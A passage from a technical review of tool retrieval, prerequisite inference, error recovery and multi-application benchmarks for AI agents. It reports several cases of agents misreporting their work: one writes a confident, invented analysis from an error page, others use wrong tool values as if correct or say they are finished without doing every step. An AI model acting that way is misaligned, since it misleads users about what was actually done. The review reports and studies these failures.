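| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 8% | 177 |
| 5 | 82% | 96% | 79% | 30% | 885 |
| 10 | 88% | 93% | 82% | 37% | 1,770 |
| 20 | 92% | 89% | 82% | 37% | 3,540 |
| 50 | 95% | 82% | 78% | 29% | 8,850 |

Showing the model five tools instead of one helps a great deal. Going from 10 to 20 doubles the tokens without improving results, because the model's extra mistakes cancel out the better coverage. Lists longer than 20 make results worse. Lengthening the list is worthwhile only while the chance that it includes the right tool grows by a larger proportion than the model's chance of picking that tool from the list shrinks.

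Real measurements show a similar pattern. On LiveMCPBench, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 64.2% of the time when each search returned one tool, and 78.9% of the time when it returned either five or ten. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, success rose until the list reached 20 candidates and was no higher with 30. The best length depends on the catalogue and the model. A stronger model, whose c falls more slowly, can use a longer list, but five to 20 tools per search is a reasonable range to test first.

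On LiveMCPBench, the sixth to tenth results brought no gain. Mo and colleagues conclude that the search was not finding more usable tools, although the catalogue had them. A second query in different words might find them, but showing more results from the same poor query won't. When a goal needs several tools, searching for each one separately also keeps each choice small. Five searches with five results each can give the agent 25 tools, but it chooses among only five at a time.

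## Recovering steps the request does not mention

Searching for each tool separately works only if the agent knows which tools to look for. Users describe the result they want and leave out the steps that make it possible. Someone who asks to move an alarm doesn't say that the phone application requires a login. In the client-visit example, the user doesn't mention email addresses, but the agent needs them to email the team.

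Dependency inference means using the goal and the available tools to work out which necessary steps the request leaves out. For example, the agent may have to log in, look up an identifier such as a contact's phone number, put a system into the right state, or convert data to another format.

### First calls that nobody asked for

In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) examined unstated steps while producing training data for small models. They had a language model write a chain of tool calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones, then write a user request that mentions only some of the calls. In one example, the user asks only for a film ticket, but the agent has to check showtimes before it can book one.

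In this data, the first call of a conversation is always unstated. Only about 57% of these calls were lookups, though the researchers expected nearly all of them to be. Among the others, calls that calculated a number were the most common, at about 30%, followed by calls that created something. For example, the agent must calculate how much electricity a refrigerator uses before it can find the refrigerator's carbon footprint, and it must create a business card before it can put a name at the bottom.

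The split is approximate because the researchers identified lookups by words such as "search", "get" or "find" in the tool's name, which excludes tools like `check_movie_showtimes`. The chains were also generated by a model, so the shares don't show how often real users leave out each kind of step. Still, an agent that considers only search tools when looking for missing steps would overlook many of them.

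Small models seem to need practice with such requests. Crouse and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 of their examples and tested it on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling. The model scored 28.5%, compared with 24.5% when the training requests spelled out every step.

### Why similarity search misses them

A search that ranks tools by their similarity to the request usually finds the tool that produces the result. But similarity doesn't help it find a tool that must run first and does something quite different. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give three examples in *LIBRA*.

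| Request | Tool that matches it | Rank | Prerequisite | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an alarm | `update_alarm` | 1 | `login` | 28 |
| Show the end of a newly created file | `tail` | 3 | `touch`, which creates the file | 16 |
| Calculate NPR2, a measure of a molecule's shape | `GetNPR2` | 1 | `SELFIEStoSMILES`, which converts one chemical notation to another | 169 |

The shortlists held 10 or 15 tools and left out all three prerequisites. Rewording the tools' descriptions wouldn't help much, since an accurate description of a login tool has nothing to do with alarms. The search lacks a record of which tools depend on which. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) describes a similar system that retrieves skills together with what they depend on. The paper counts retrieving a set without its prerequisites as a different error from never finding the right skill.

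### Testing links by running the tools

LIBRA builds such a record before any user makes a request. It needs only the tools' documentation and a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software that it can reset after each test. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the documentation of one tool and writes a contract for it. The contract lists calls to try, outputs that other tools could use, and signs of success and failure.
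2. The system runs those calls in the sandbox. If a result matches neither the signs of success nor those of failure, the model revises the contract, at most twice.
3. The system runs one tool and passes its output to another tool that accepts the same type of data.
4. If the second call works, the system restores the saved state and repeats the call with a made-up value, or with no value if the input is optional. If the repeat fails, the later tool depends on the earlier one's output, and the system keeps the link.

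The repeated call distinguishes a real dependency from a coincidence. A payment card number and a transaction number may both be whole numbers, but a tool that looks up transactions will reject a card number. For tools that change the state of the system instead of returning a value, LIBRA makes the same call before and after running the possible prerequisite, and keeps the link only if the first call fails and the second succeeds.

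If the call also works with the made-up value, LIBRA keeps a weaker link, provided that the output and input names have similar meanings. This matters for the client visit because many email tools accept any well-formed address, even an invented one. The strict test detects only what a call needs to run, so it would not show that the agent needs contact lookup to find the right address.

The 473 tools in AppWorld, the simulated environment of everyday applications, gave 581,690 combinations to check. LIBRA kept 1,946 of these as links, or about one in 300. The process took over four hours with 96 CPU workers.

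### How a link changes the ranking

When a request arrives, LIBRA first ranks the tools by similarity, with each score s running from 0 to 1. It then raises the prerequisites of the tools at the top. If u is a prerequisite and C is the set of top-ranked tools linked to it, the new score is

s′(u) = max(s(u), [s(u) + Σ s(t)] / [1 + |C|]),

where the sum runs over the tools t in C. In words, the system averages the prerequisite's score with the scores of the tools that need it, and uses the average if it is higher.

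Suppose a login tool scores 0.40 and the alarm tool that needs it scores 0.80. The login tool's new score is the average of the two, (0.40 + 0.80)/2, or 0.60. If a second linked tool scores 0.70, the average becomes (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.70)/3, or 0.63. Averaging keeps the login tool from ranking first for almost every request, which would happen with a plain sum because so many tools depend on it.

The average can also raise a needed tool too little. In one BFCL case, a car's engine won't start until the doors are locked. The engine tool ranked tenth for the request, and its link to the door-locking tool raised that tool from 55th to 35th, still too low for a list of 15.

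LIBRA also limits how many links it follows. Even when a tested link shows that one tool can supply another, the request may not call for that link. For each input, LIBRA keeps at most two tools that could supply it: the one whose output has the most similar name and the one most similar to the request. On SciToolEval, a set of scientific computing tasks, following every link cut recall from 91.1% to 76.4%, which is lower than similarity search achieved without any links.

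### What the links add

The table shows the percentage of required tools that reached the shortlist under each of four methods, all using the same small embedding model. "Matching types" links two tools if the output of one has the same data type as the input of the other, without running them. "Guessed links" come from a language model that judged each pair of tools by their documentation, following an earlier method called Tool Graph Retriever.

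| Test | Length of list | Similarity only | Matching types | Guessed links | LIBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| SciToolEval | 10 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 |
| BFCL | 15 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 86.4 |

Matching types added almost nothing, so most of LIBRA's benefit comes from testing the links. Guessed links produced well over half of the gain on AppWorld but hurt results on SciToolEval, where many tools handle similar chemical data and a plausible link is often wrong.

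The largest gain was on AppWorld, whose tasks need 8.18 tools on average. With similarity search, the list of 15 tools included about 2.3 of them. With LIBRA it included about 3.3, so it still lacked about five. An agent limited to the tools on that list would fail most of these tasks.

Li and colleagues tracked every required tool that similarity search had left off the list. The figures are percentages of those tools.

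| Outcome | AppWorld (860 tools) | BFCL (224) | SciToolEval (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 18.3 | 33.5 | 58.8 |
| No link from this tool in the library | 65.1 | 2.7 | 38.8 |
| The tool that needs it was not near the top either | 13.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| The system picked another provider | 3.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| The link raised it, but not far enough | 0.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 |

Many links are missing on AppWorld because LIBRA couldn't test them in advance. To send a text message, an agent must search the contacts for a phone number. But LIBRA builds its library before the user has said whom to contact, so its contact search returned nothing and it had no number to pass on. Contact lookup for the client visit could fail in the same way. The 65.1% probably also includes some tools that aren't prerequisites of anything, and no dependency library could recover those.

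The link between a tool and its prerequisite has no effect when the tool itself is missing from the top results. For one request, a file system's `create_file` tool ranked 387th, and the `login` tool it depends on ranked 99th. In another case, the user wanted to follow every artist on their liked albums. The agent needed `show_album` to get each artist's identifier, but the system chose `show_following_artists`, which supplies the same kind of identifier and sounds closer to the request.

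Promoting one tool can also push another off a fixed-length list. On AppWorld, LIBRA recovered about 157 required tools, but the number of required tools on the lists rose by only about 139. Roughly 18 required tools that similarity search had found must therefore have dropped off.

These results are for the shortlist that a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model returns from a single search. When the researchers let three language models of 9 to 12 billion parameters search up to ten times, LIBRA's advantage fell from 12.0 to 8.5 points on AppWorld and from 7.0 to 1.3 on SciToolEval. The models chose tools but did not run them, so they never saw an error message. A frontier model probably knows that a phone application may need a login, and it can search again when a call fails. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-5 completed only four fewer tasks when it had to search for tools. The 12-point gain on AppWorld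 is therefore a poor guide to how many more tasks a leading agent would complete.

### Guessing the links from documentation

Many tools have no sandbox, so researchers often ask a language model to infer the links from documentation. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolBench*, show a model two tools at a time and ask whether one can follow the other. They don't use the written answer. They take the scores ℓ that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and convert them to a probability,

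P(link) = exp(ℓ_yes/T) / [exp(ℓ_yes/T) + exp(ℓ_no/T)],

where the constant T adjusts how confident the model appears. If P exceeds a threshold, they add the link to the graph.

The researchers compared the result with links that people had checked. Scores were highest on a collection of everyday services, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98. But people had approved all 1,560 possible ordered pairs of its 40 tools (40 × 39), so a program that always answered "yes" would score perfectly. The two other sets are better tests, since people approved only 44% and 29% of the possible pairs. In those sets, about one guessed link in six was wrong (precision 0.81 and 0.85), and about a quarter of the approved links were missing (recall 0.75 and 0.77).

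Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, applied the same idea to 50,011 tools. Three language models voted on each pair of tools they examined, and a fourth broke ties. The votes produced 43,087 strict dependencies and 104,416 looser links, where one tool may usefully run before another. During training, the researchers use the graph of these links to reward a model for planning its calls in a workable order. Working from documentation makes this scale possible, but nobody ran the tools to check the links.

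Guo and colleagues also used guessed links to write test tasks over a mixed set of 197 tools from several domains. In one task, a user wants to know the sentiment of a recorded speech, which requires converting the audio to text first. GPT-4.1's F1 for choosing tools was 99.6% on the everyday services and 72.0% on the mixed set. DeepSeek-V3 scored 99.7% and 71.4%, and ToolACE-2-8B, a small model trained for tool use, scored 99.6% and 63.8%.

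The drop is large, but unstated steps explain only part of it. The mixed set has almost five times as many tools, and some of its tasks may depend on links that the model guessed wrongly. Many requests also name every step, such as one that asks for a pizza, then a taxi, then a text message saying that both are on the way. Human experts rated the complexity of the mixed tasks at only 2.12 out of 5. No tools ran in the test, so a model could not correct its plan.

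Models identify the links between tools less accurately than the tools themselves. In *TaskBench* (2023), the F1 for links was about 20 points lower than the F1 for tools across all the models, including GPT-4. Part of that gap arises because a model can't get a link right unless it has found both tools. If it finds each one 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only 81% of the time. Newer models still have trouble with links. In *RecToolBench* (2026), which tests agents that recommend items from loosely worded requests, the most common failure of GPT-5.4 at the L4 setting was running tools before their prerequisites or skipping a required check. This accounted for 54.1% of cases, although some runs failed in more than one way.

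### A plan can obey every link and still be wrong

Another approach trains the links between tools into the model itself. *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool its own token, so the model writes a plan as a series of tool tokens and can't invent a tool that doesn't exist. The model first learns to predict which tools may follow each one, then learns to plan from solved examples. Finally, it writes its own plans while a frozen copy that can see the correct answer guides it at each step. This teaches the model to continue sensibly after an early mistake.

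The table gives the percentage of plans that exactly matched the reference when Llama-3.2-3B was the base model. GNN4Plan chooses each next tool from those the graph allows. ToolGen also gives each tool a token, but it learns nothing about the links between tools.

| Method | HuggingFace | Multimedia | UltraTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4Plan | 18.4 | 37.7 | 16.8 | 6.6 |
| ToolGen | 57.2 | 67.8 | 58.6 | 33.0 |
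| GRAFT | 62.4 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 41.8 |

Every step in GNN4Plan's plans followed a legal link, but most of the plans were wrong. A graph of all possible links contains many legal routes, and only a few lead to the user's goal. For the client visit, searching for a file and then emailing it is a legal sequence, but it sends last year's deck.

Training on the links adds only about two points to GRAFT's scores. Without it, the score fell from 62.4% to 60.3% on HuggingFace and from 74.8% to 72.9% on Multimedia, so most of GRAFT's advantage over GNN4Plan comes from other parts of the training. The model has to learn a token for every tool, so a company that adds an application would need to train it again. Gao and colleagues name the lack of feedback from running the tools as a limitation.

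### Showing only the next useful tool

If a system knows what each tool needs and produces, it can work out which sequence of tools reaches the goal and hide the rest. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) adapts this idea from classical planning, where researchers have described actions by their preconditions and effects since the 1970s.

Each tool i has a set of facts it requires, Rᵢ, and a set it produces, Eᵢ. The tool can run when every fact in Rᵢ is known, and running it adds Eᵢ to the known facts. The system searches for the shortest sequence of tools that produces every fact in the goal. It then shows the model only the first tool in that sequence and repeats the search after each call.

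A request to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m. gives the system the date, a description of the event and the new time. The goal is an updated event. `update_event` needs the event's identifier, which `search_events` supplies, so the system shows the model only `search_events` at first. It hides the tools for creating and deleting events because they don't lead to the goal, even though they also concern the calendar.

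The test used 102 tasks, 100 made-up tools and four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro Preview and Nova 2 Lite. The wrong-call figures are averages per task.

| Tools the model sees | Tools per step | Success | Wrong calls | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
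| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| All that can run now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| All on the shortest route | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| The next on the shortest route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

Shortening the list of tools doesn't always help. Keyword matching did worse than showing every tool, partly because it can leave out one the task needs. Showing only the tools that could run also did worse, even though that list always includes the right one. Perhaps the models chose better when they could also see later tools and work back from them, but the researchers didn't test this.

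The 99% mostly measures the planner. When only one tool is shown, the model just has to fill in the inputs. The researchers also supplied the goal, the starting facts, and the facts each tool needs and produces, but with a vague request, much of the difficulty is finding the goal. The method can't remove a fact once it has been established, so it can't represent a login that expires. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even when shown all 100 tools, so the filter only reduced its token use and prevented a few wrong calls. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and weaker model, rose from 48% to 94% with the filter.

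The filter also improves safety, because an agent can't send or delete something too early if it can't yet see the tool for doing so. With every tool visible, the researchers counted about three premature actions like these per 100 tasks, and 11 for Nova 2 Lite. They counted almost none when only the next tool was visible.

### Whether a failed call reveals what is missing

One objection is that an agent doesn't need to foresee the steps a request leaves out. It can call the alarm tool, read that it has to log in first, log in and try again. *ToolSandbox* (2024) tested this kind of recovery. If an agent tries to send a message while the phone's cellular service is off, the tool returns an error, and the agent should then turn the service on and resend the message.

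The best recent evidence comes from Xu and Wu (2026), *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. In September 2026, they tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 168 scenarios. In each scenario, a call fails partway through a task, and the researchers vary the error message. The agent counts as recovering if everything is in the right state when its turn ends. The table gives the average recovery rate in percent, and its last column uses the better of two wordings.

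| What went wrong | "Operation failed." | Cause stated | Cause and a correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Missing input | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| Item doesn't exist | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 |

When the mistake was in the agent's own call, the wording hardly mattered, because the agent could see what to correct. An expired login is closer to a forgotten prerequisite, and the objection largely holds there, since agents recovered 82% of the time once they knew the cause. But those agents had logged in earlier in the same conversation and had the login tool on their list, whereas an agent whose search had ranked `login` 28th would first have to find it.

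When agents lacked a permission, another login would have solved the problem, but none tried it when the error message gave only the cause. When the message named the login tool, 53% recovered. Stopping is often the right response to a refusal of permission, so the failure to try another login may partly reflect caution. However, agents also stopped at a rate limit, where repeating the call immediately would have worked. They did better there when the error message was just "Operation failed.", which led many of them to try again.

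Agents can recover less often with bad advice than with no advice. When a login had expired, some messages included an instruction to run a terminal command, but the agent had no terminal. With these messages, average recovery fell from 82% to 45%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 75% to 6%. In most of its failed runs, Astra asked the user to sign in or pointed to the command, although it could have used the login tool itself. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally.

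When real software suggests a fix for a login or credential error, it rarely names a tool to call. Among 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers, 67 about logins or credentials suggested a next step, and in 62 of them the step was a terminal command, a change of settings or a visit to a web page. Server developers can instead name the tool that solves the problem, as in "Call ticket_login first", which brought the recovery rate to 84%. Someone who builds an agent on other people's servers can have a small model delete the advice and keep the cause of the error, which brought the rate to 82%. Deleting the advice suits expired logins but not rate limits, where the agent needs to be told to call again.

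### Wasted steps

Even when errors are clear, learning from them takes extra calls. In ToolSandbox, a phone in low battery mode can't turn on cellular service, which it needs to send a message. An agent that knows this needs three calls to turn off low battery mode, turn on the service, and send the message. An agent that learns from errors needs five, because its first attempts to send the message and turn on the service both fail. For a chain of d prerequisites, an agent that knows them in advance needs d + 1 calls, and one that learns from errors needs 2d + 1.

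The risk of stopping also grows with each error. If an agent recovers from each error 82% of the time, independently, it recovers from two in a row 67% of the time and from three 55% of the time. The AppWorld tasks need eight tools on average, so an agent could encounter several such errors in one task.

An agent can avoid repeating this effort by keeping notes. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) includes examples of advice that systems wrote after earlier runs. According to one note, starting a car's engine or navigating may require other actions first, and the agent should use the tools' feedback to work out and take those actions, continuing until the job is done. Another piece of advice is to try the smallest valid call before asking the user for details that may not be necessary. That is good advice for a call that only reads data, but it could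 be costly for one that makes a payment.

### Calls that succeed when they should not

Agents can learn from errors only when tools return them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, they treated it as a problem in only 58.8%. In the rest of those trials, they used the wrong value or reported it as if it were correct.

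*Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a case from a working system in which an agent received a stored error page instead of the content it had requested. The agent treated the page as that content and wrote a confident, invented analysis. In that system, people first discovered 70% of the silent failures by reading the output.

Software can catch some of these failures. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a system that checks every tool result before the agent sees it. For example, the system tests whether a search tool is ignoring a filter by repeating the search with a different filter value and checking that the results change. If a result fails its check, the system repeats the original call. If the new result also fails and the check is reliable enough, the system withholds the doubtful values and points the agent to another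 tool that could do the step. It estimates a check's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct results that have passed the check, so the estimate falls to 1% after 98 such results.

These checks look for tools that malfunction, but a skipped prerequisite can do harm even when every tool works. If the agent searches for "client deck" without first finding the client's name in the calendar, it may find another client's deck. If it skips contact lookup and guesses a colleague's address, the email may go to a stranger with the same name. In the AirPods example from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests, the earbuds likewise connect without error, but the sound settings are still wrong.

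An agent can learn from errors when a call only reads data or is easy to undo, but a confidential deck sent to the wrong person can't be recalled, so even a clear error would come too late. When a call is hard to undo, recording where each input came from, as recommended earlier for guesses and defaults, also exposes skipped steps. If an email address came from neither the user nor a lookup, the agent has skipped a step, even though the email tool would accept the address.

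Tool developers can help by stating prerequisites in each tool's description, for example that `add_item` needs a basket number from `create_basket`. They can also run tests like LIBRA's on the tools whose actions are hardest to undo, because a payment or an email that fails in a sandbox reveals the missing step without affecting anyone.

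## Assembling a workflow across several applications

An agent preparing for the client visit has to choose the applications, find their tools, run any prerequisite steps and use each result in the next step. Several benchmarks test this whole process with requests that rarely name a tool. Leading models pass nearly 90% of the tasks on one benchmark and fewer than half on others, so readers need to know what a benchmark counts as success to interpret its scores.

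### Scoring the answer instead of the route

*MCP-Atlas* is the largest of these tests. Experts wrote its 1,000 tasks and spent an average of 4.6 hours on each. The tasks draw on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools, and 98.6% of tasks need tools from at least two servers. Each task gives the model 6 to 37 tools and requires two to eight of them.

Different tools can lead to the same answer, so the benchmark doesn't score the model's choice of tools. The experts instead split each correct answer into claims, which are separate facts that a judge can check one at a time. A task has 4.7 claims on average. A language model acts as judge, reads the final answer and gives each claim a score s of 1, 0.5 or 0. The coverage of a task with n claims is the average,

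coverage = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n,

and the model passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

In one of the public tasks, a user researching advertising wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on ad controls. The user also wants the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate, among those that began between 2015 and 2023. The model has 12 tools to choose from and needs three: a search of arXiv (a public archive of research papers), a search of the company's Notion workspace, and a query of the database that the Notion search finds. The nine distractors include three other Notion tools, three Slack tools and one that reads a stored "knowledge graph".

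The user mentions "our own online database" but not Notion. The agent has to work out where the company would keep its campaign records and find the database before querying it. The paper search depends on neither step, so it can run at any time.

The answer has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie between campaigns at 15%, their start dates, and their localities. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, shows two models' answers on its leaderboard page. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the knowledge graph, which held only a construction company's records. It then suggested that the user check the advertising database directly. It scored 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 on the five claims, so its coverage was 0.4 and it failed. GPT-5 queried the Notion database, noticed the tie and got full marks.

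An agent can fail this task even with the right tools. If it found the database but reported only one of the three campaigns, its five claims would probably score 1, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average gives a coverage of 0.6, which is a fail. An agent can also pass without using a required tool if only one of the five claims depends on it, because an answer that lacks one claim still has a coverage of 0.8.

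### Pass rates in 2026

The paper, from May 2026, reports results for 20 models. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which nine of them reached each of three levels of coverage. The middle column is the official pass rate.

| Model | At least 0.50 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.6 | 82.2 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5 | 79.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.6 | 78.2 | 61.8 |
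| GLM-5.1 | 88.5 | 75.6 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2 | 75.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 70.6 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 59.5 | 45.0 |
| o3 Pro | 58.4 | 44.5 | 31.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 27.1 |

Nearly all tasks have fewer than ten claims, and on those tasks an answer that misses a claim outright can't reach 0.90. The right-hand column is therefore closer to what a user means by a complete answer. By that standard, the first five models in the table succeeded on 56% to 71% of tasks, a 15-point range, though they differed by only two points in how often they got at least half of the answer.

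Newer models do better. By late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had scored 88.1% on Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the three is uncertain. The Chinese models Qwen3.8 and GLM 5.3 followed at 84.5% and 84.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.8%.

Test conditions also affect these scores. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5, which had led with 62.3% when Scale AI released the benchmark's code and data, scores 69.8% under the new rules. The choice of judge alone can change a score by several points. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and 74.5% with Claude Opus 4.6.

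According to notes on a third-party tracker of *MCP-Atlas* scores, companies that report their own results often use a different judge and run only the 500 public tasks. For example, Moonshot reported 84.2% for Kimi K3 on the public half, while Scale AI reported 82.3% on the full set. In the paper, 19 of the 20 models scored higher on the public half than on the private half, and OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points higher on average. Later models may have seen the public half's reference solutions in training, although the paper doesn't treat the gap as proof of that. Scale AI's scores on all 1,000 tasks are safer to compare.

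### How often tool choice is to blame

For every failed task in the paper, a language model read the run and picked one main cause from a list of 11. The paper gives the causes as shares of each model's failures. That makes models hard to compare, because some fail three times as often as others. A simple conversion gives the share of all tasks:

share of tasks = (1 − pass rate) × share of failures.

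Claude Opus 4.7 failed 20.9% of tasks, and a wrong tool was the main cause of 1.7% of those failures. That is about four of the 1,000 tasks, or 0.4%. The table shows four causes that may involve a missing or unsuitable tool, each as a percentage of all tasks.

| Model | All failures | Wrong tool | No tool used | Stopped early | Misunderstood the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 17.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
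| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 21.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.9 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| o3 Pro | 55.5 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 5.7 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |

The weakest models often failed without calling a single tool, although the tools they needed were always on their list. This happened on about 22% of all tasks for o3 Pro and 15% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both ran with default reasoning settings, while most of the other models in the table ran at high or maximum effort, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

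The low figures in the "wrong tool" column leave out most omissions. The judge uses that label when an agent picks a tool that can't do a step although a suitable one is available. An agent that never reaches the step requiring a tool makes no such call. For example, an agent might edit the deck for the client visit and report that it has finished, without emailing anyone. Its recall would be 4/5 because it missed the email tool, but the judge would label the failure as early stopping. "Misunderstood the task" can also include omissions, because it covers agents that overlook a key requirement in the request.

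Some failures fit two labels. GLM 4.5 searched the knowledge graph for advertising campaigns, which was the wrong tool, and then gave up without finding the campaign data, which counts as early stopping. A judge that must name one main cause could reasonably choose either one.

If every failure in the four columns came from a missing or unsuitable tool, such errors would affect 6% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for GPT-5.4. These are rough upper estimates, and the true figures must be lower because an agent can also find every tool and still stop early, for example by reading only the first page of a long list.

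The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 need extra caution. The paper concludes that the newest models largely no longer stop early and now fail when they combine the evidence. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, early stopping did fall from 8.4% of tasks to 0.8%, while errors in combining correct results rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. But GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, from two other companies, show almost the same pattern. In all three models, early stopping causes less than 4% of failures, wrong tools cause 4% or less, and logical errors cause about 9% to 11%. In each of the other 17 models, early stopping causes at least 11%, wrong tools more than 6%, and logical errors less than 6%.

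A change in how the judge assigned labels would explain this pattern more simply than three unrelated models changing in the same way at the same time. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. For a leading model of early 2026, a wrong-tool rate of 2% to 3% of tasks is therefore a safer estimate than 0.4%. Muse Spark 1.1 now fails only 11.9% of tasks for any reason, so tool choice can't cause failures in more than that share, however the judge labels them.

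### Longer lists of tools

MCP-Atlas makes the task easier for the model in two ways. The short list of tools always contains every required one, so the agent never has to search a catalogue as it does on LiveMCPBench. MCP-Atlas also removes ambiguity from its tasks, so each goal has one checkable answer and the agent has no reason to ask a question. High pass rates therefore show that leading models can usually connect a clear goal to tools they have already been given.

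Lengthening the short list of tools is one way to see how much it matters. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave models 76 to 125 tools from 15 servers and set them 101 tasks that need 5.4 tool calls on average and 15 at most. The tasks use live data, so a fixed answer would soon be out of date. A reference agent therefore follows a checked plan while the tested agent works on the same task, and a judge compares the two results. Only a result with the top mark counts as a success.

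In one of the hard tasks, a father wants to surprise his son with a basketball game. The only clue to the boy's favorite team is that a Spielberg science-fiction film inspired its name. The agent has to identify the Toronto Raptors, find their arena, and list Airbnb properties within a 12-minute walk at 5 km/h, which is one kilometer. The game is 60 days away and the family arrives the night before, so the agent must search for a room on day 59. The request names Airbnb but none of the tools for the other steps.

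GPT-5 succeeded on 58.4% of the tasks, including 86.7% of the easy ones and 39.0% of the hard ones. With extra time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 43.6%, the highest score for a model not made by OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 41.6%. All three models date from 2025.

The researchers also varied the number of servers from 6 to 15. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did about equally well at every number, while weaker models often did worse with more distractors. So the short lists in MCP-Atlas probably don't explain much of the leading models' success, at least compared with lists of around a hundred tools. The experiment stopped just short of OpenAI's limit of 128 tools, so it can't show what happens with thousands.

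Yin and colleagues sorted failures into seven types. Unlike the MCP-Atlas list, theirs has a separate type for requirements that the agent ignores, choosing no tool for them. Correctly formed calls with the wrong content, such as an unsuitable search phrase or the identifier of the wrong item, were more common than either omissions or wrong tools. They occurred on 16% to 25% of all tasks for the top models and on more than 40% for weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini.

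Some of these errors may lie in the reference plans. In one published example, the user asks for the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the plan's search query is "AI art generator tutorial". An agent that searched for the user's own words would find different videos and could fail the task even though it followed the request.

### Suitable tools in the wrong order

An agent's final answer shows little about whether it respected the dependencies between tools. *MCP-Bench* scores this separately. The model o4-mini created the benchmark's 104 tasks by finding chains of tools in which one tool's output feeds the next, then writing a task around each chain. It then reworded the tasks to remove the tool names and the steps. Fifty-six tasks use one server, and 48 use two or three. Every task also comes with ten distractor servers, which add more than 100 tools.

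Removing the names doesn't always make a request vague. In one example, a user planning a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver asks for park alerts, visitor center hours, campsites, weather, driving times and changes in elevation. The useful tools include `getAlerts`, `getVisitorCenters`, `getCampgrounds` and `maps_elevation`, so a model can infer them almost directly from the wording.

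A judge, again o4-mini, rates each run from 1 to 10 on six aspects. It does this five times, with the aspects in a different order each time, because the order can influence its ratings. The benchmark then averages the ratings and rescales them to between 0 and 1. The table shows five of the six aspects.

| Model | Suitable tools | Correct inputs | Dependencies | Efficiency | Task fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
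| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| o3 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
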